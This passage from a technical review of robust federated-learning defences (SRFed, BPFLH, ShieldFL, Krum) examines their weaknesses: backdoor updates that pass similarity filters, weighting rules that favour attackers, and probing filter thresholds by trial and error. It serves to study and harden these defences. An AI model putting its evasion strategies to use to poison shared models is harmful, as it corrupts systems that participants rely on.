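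The key-holding server may learn even more. If the secret multiplier is the same for all entries, as the notation suggests, the server can work it out. For the two honest updates in the table, the differences between the absolute values are 0.2 and −0.2. With a multiplier of 5, the server sees 1 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 2. It later decrypts the true total, 0.4, to calculate the dissimilarity. Dividing 2 by 0.4 gives the multiplier, 5, which the server can then use to recover the exact difference for every parameter.

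### SRFed compares models layer by layer

SRFed scores each layer separately to keep honest differences in one layer from hiding a malicious change in another. Suppose honest clients differ by about 10 in the first layer and 0.1 in the last, and an attacker changes the last layer by 1. The distance over both layers is about 10.05, compared with 10 between honest clients, so the attack is barely noticeable. In the last layer alone, the attacker's change is ten times the normal difference.

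However, SRFed combines the layer scores again when it clusters the clients. It uses K-means, which compares clients by the Euclidean distance between their lists of scores, so large variation in the first layer's scores can still hide the attack. Dividing each layer's scores by their typical spread would reduce this problem, but the published formula doesn't do this.

Lu's proof assumes that malicious and honest models differ noticeably and that the gap widens as training continues. The proof therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps the gap small.

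### Why backdoors can pass length and similarity checks

None of the accuracy results above measures backdoors, which can be harder to filter than attacks on overall accuracy. A backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger, so the attacker can combine it with an honest update to make the whole update look normal.

In a simplified model with two parameters, honest clients send the update (1, 0), and only the backdoor depends on the second parameter. An attacker sends (1, 0.3), which has a length of 1.04 and a cosine similarity of 0.96 to an honest update, so a filter that tolerates differences between clients would accept it. If 10% of clients do this, the average update is (1, 0.03), which moves the second parameter by 1.5 over 50 rounds. Real backdoors fade, as noted earlier, so the attackers may have to keep sending these updates.

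Rules that reward similarity can give this attacker more influence. In an optional step, Lesaignoux and colleagues weight each accepted client by 1 / (1 − s), where s is its cosine similarity to the sum of all updates. Nine honest clients with a similarity of 0.9 each get a weight of 10, while an attacker with a similarity of 0.99 gets 100, which is 53% of the total. The attacker's share would be larger if the honest clients' data were less similar. An update with a similarity of 0.99 can still have a harmful component equal to 14% of its length, and the rule would give that component about five times the effect it would have under equal weights.

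### Limits on what any filter can tolerate

A filter that uses only the updates can't reliably withstand attacks by half of the clients. If five clients send 1 and five send −1, the server can't tell from the updates which group is honest. It needs other information, such as the clean dataset in FLTrust. Lu reports that SRFed's filter beat one particular attack with half of the clients malicious, but this doesn't show that it can withstand that many attackers in general. Lu's proof requires an honest majority, as does the one for BPFLH.

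Individual rules and protocols allow fewer attackers. Krum's condition allows at most 48 among 100 clients or 18 among 40. The secret-sharing schemes described earlier allow even fewer because the server also has to correct false results. BREA allowed 12 attackers among 40 clients in its tests, and RFLPA's settings allow nine among 100.

Uneven data cause an error that no rule can remove, even when attackers are a small minority. Suppose nine clients send 0 and a tenth sends 1. The correct average is 0.1 if all ten are honest and 0 if the tenth is malicious. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them.

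The same argument works for any share α of clients that might be malicious. If the honest values can have a standard deviation of ζ, no rule can guarantee an error below

(ζ / 2) · √(α / (1 − α))

This is about 0.17 ζ for α = 10% and about 0.33 ζ for α = 30%. Adding clients doesn't reduce it if the share of attackers stays the same, and neither does adding data per client if the clients' data come from different sources. Yin and colleagues calculated a limit that does shrink as clients collect more examples, but only because they assumed that all honest data come from the same distribution.

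Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their repair of ShieldFL. They state that training converges at the same rate as plain averaging, and that the error after T rounds has one part proportional to 1/√T and another proportional to the share of attackers. Quadrupling the rounds would halve the first part but leave the second unchanged. They add that the second part shrinks as more trusted clients take part. With uneven data, it can't shrink towards zero unless the share of attackers also falls.

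### How demanding were the tests?

Most of the evidence comes from small datasets and networks. Zhu and colleagues' network reached only about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack, whereas the ResNet-18 in the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues reached 71%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the computing demands of homomorphic encryption limited their tests, and they plan to use medical images and FEMNIST, which involves thousands of clients.

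Many of the attacks were also weak or easy to recognise. In one of BPFLH's main tests, with 10% of clients flipping labels on IID MNIST data, plain averaging lost less than 1 point of accuracy, so a filter had almost nothing to prevent. Direct model poisoning did far more damage, but in the same setting the coordinate-wise median restored accuracy to 98.5%, only 0.2 points below BPFLH.

Lu's untargeted attack added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every parameter. In a network with 100,000 parameters, this noise would have a length of about 158. In clipping tests by Sun and colleagues, which also used handwritten digits, most honest updates were shorter than 2, so a simple length limit would counter most of the attack. In Lu's MNIST tests, the coordinate-wise median was the only other method to stay above 90% accuracy once at least 30% of clients sent noise.

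The designers of a defence usually choose the attacks and run the competing schemes themselves. They know their own scheme best and may tune it more carefully than the others. Their comparisons may still be right, but independent tests that use the same attacks and spend equal effort on each scheme would be stronger evidence.

Some filters also need the operator to estimate the number of attackers in advance. If eight honest clients send 1 and two attackers send −20, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end still includes an attacker and gives −1.6. Dropping two from each end gives the correct result, 1. Dropping four would also work but would leave only two clients' values. An experimenter knows the number of attackers and can choose the best setting, but a real operator has to guess. The number can also change between rounds, as *EnCAgg* points out. BPFLH and SRFed calculate their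 cut-offs from the updates, but they still depend on an honest majority.

### Attackers who respond to the filter

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Lu tested attacks designed to get past their own filters. Wu and colleagues report that their scheme effectively mitigated an attack in which the attacker adjusts malicious updates based on the honest ones, but they acknowledge that it doesn't fully address backdoors that change during training to avoid detection.

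An attacker who knew Wu and colleagues' scheme might also strike early. In an optional step, the server blends each client's trust-based weight with an equal share. The blend is all equal share when a warm-up period ends and shifts to the trust-based weight by the last round. Halfway between these points, a client with a trust-based weight of zero still gets half of an equal share. The formula doesn't cap the equal share's proportion of the blend, so during the warm-up it gives less trusted clients more weight than more trusted ones. But the paper's formula for the final average uses the unblended weights, so the two formulas would produce different results in the early rounds.

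Feedback helps an attacker find a filter's limit by trial and error. In SRFed, the server sends all clients a list of the clients it has accepted. BPFLH's clients learn how many updates passed, because they divide the total by that number. An attacker could send slightly stronger updates each round until the filter rejected one, then stay just below that level.

Hiding the selection, as Lesaignoux and colleagues do, makes this harder, but the new global model can still reveal the decision. If the server averages ten equally weighted updates, an attacker can add 0.5 to a parameter that honest clients leave unchanged. The parameter then rises by 0.05 if the attacker's update passed and stays the same if it didn't. If the limit is fixed, the attacker could test the midpoint of the remaining range each round and shrink that range by a factor of about 1,000 in ten rounds. A limit that changes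 from round to round would make the search less precise, but the attacker would still learn which of its updates had passed.
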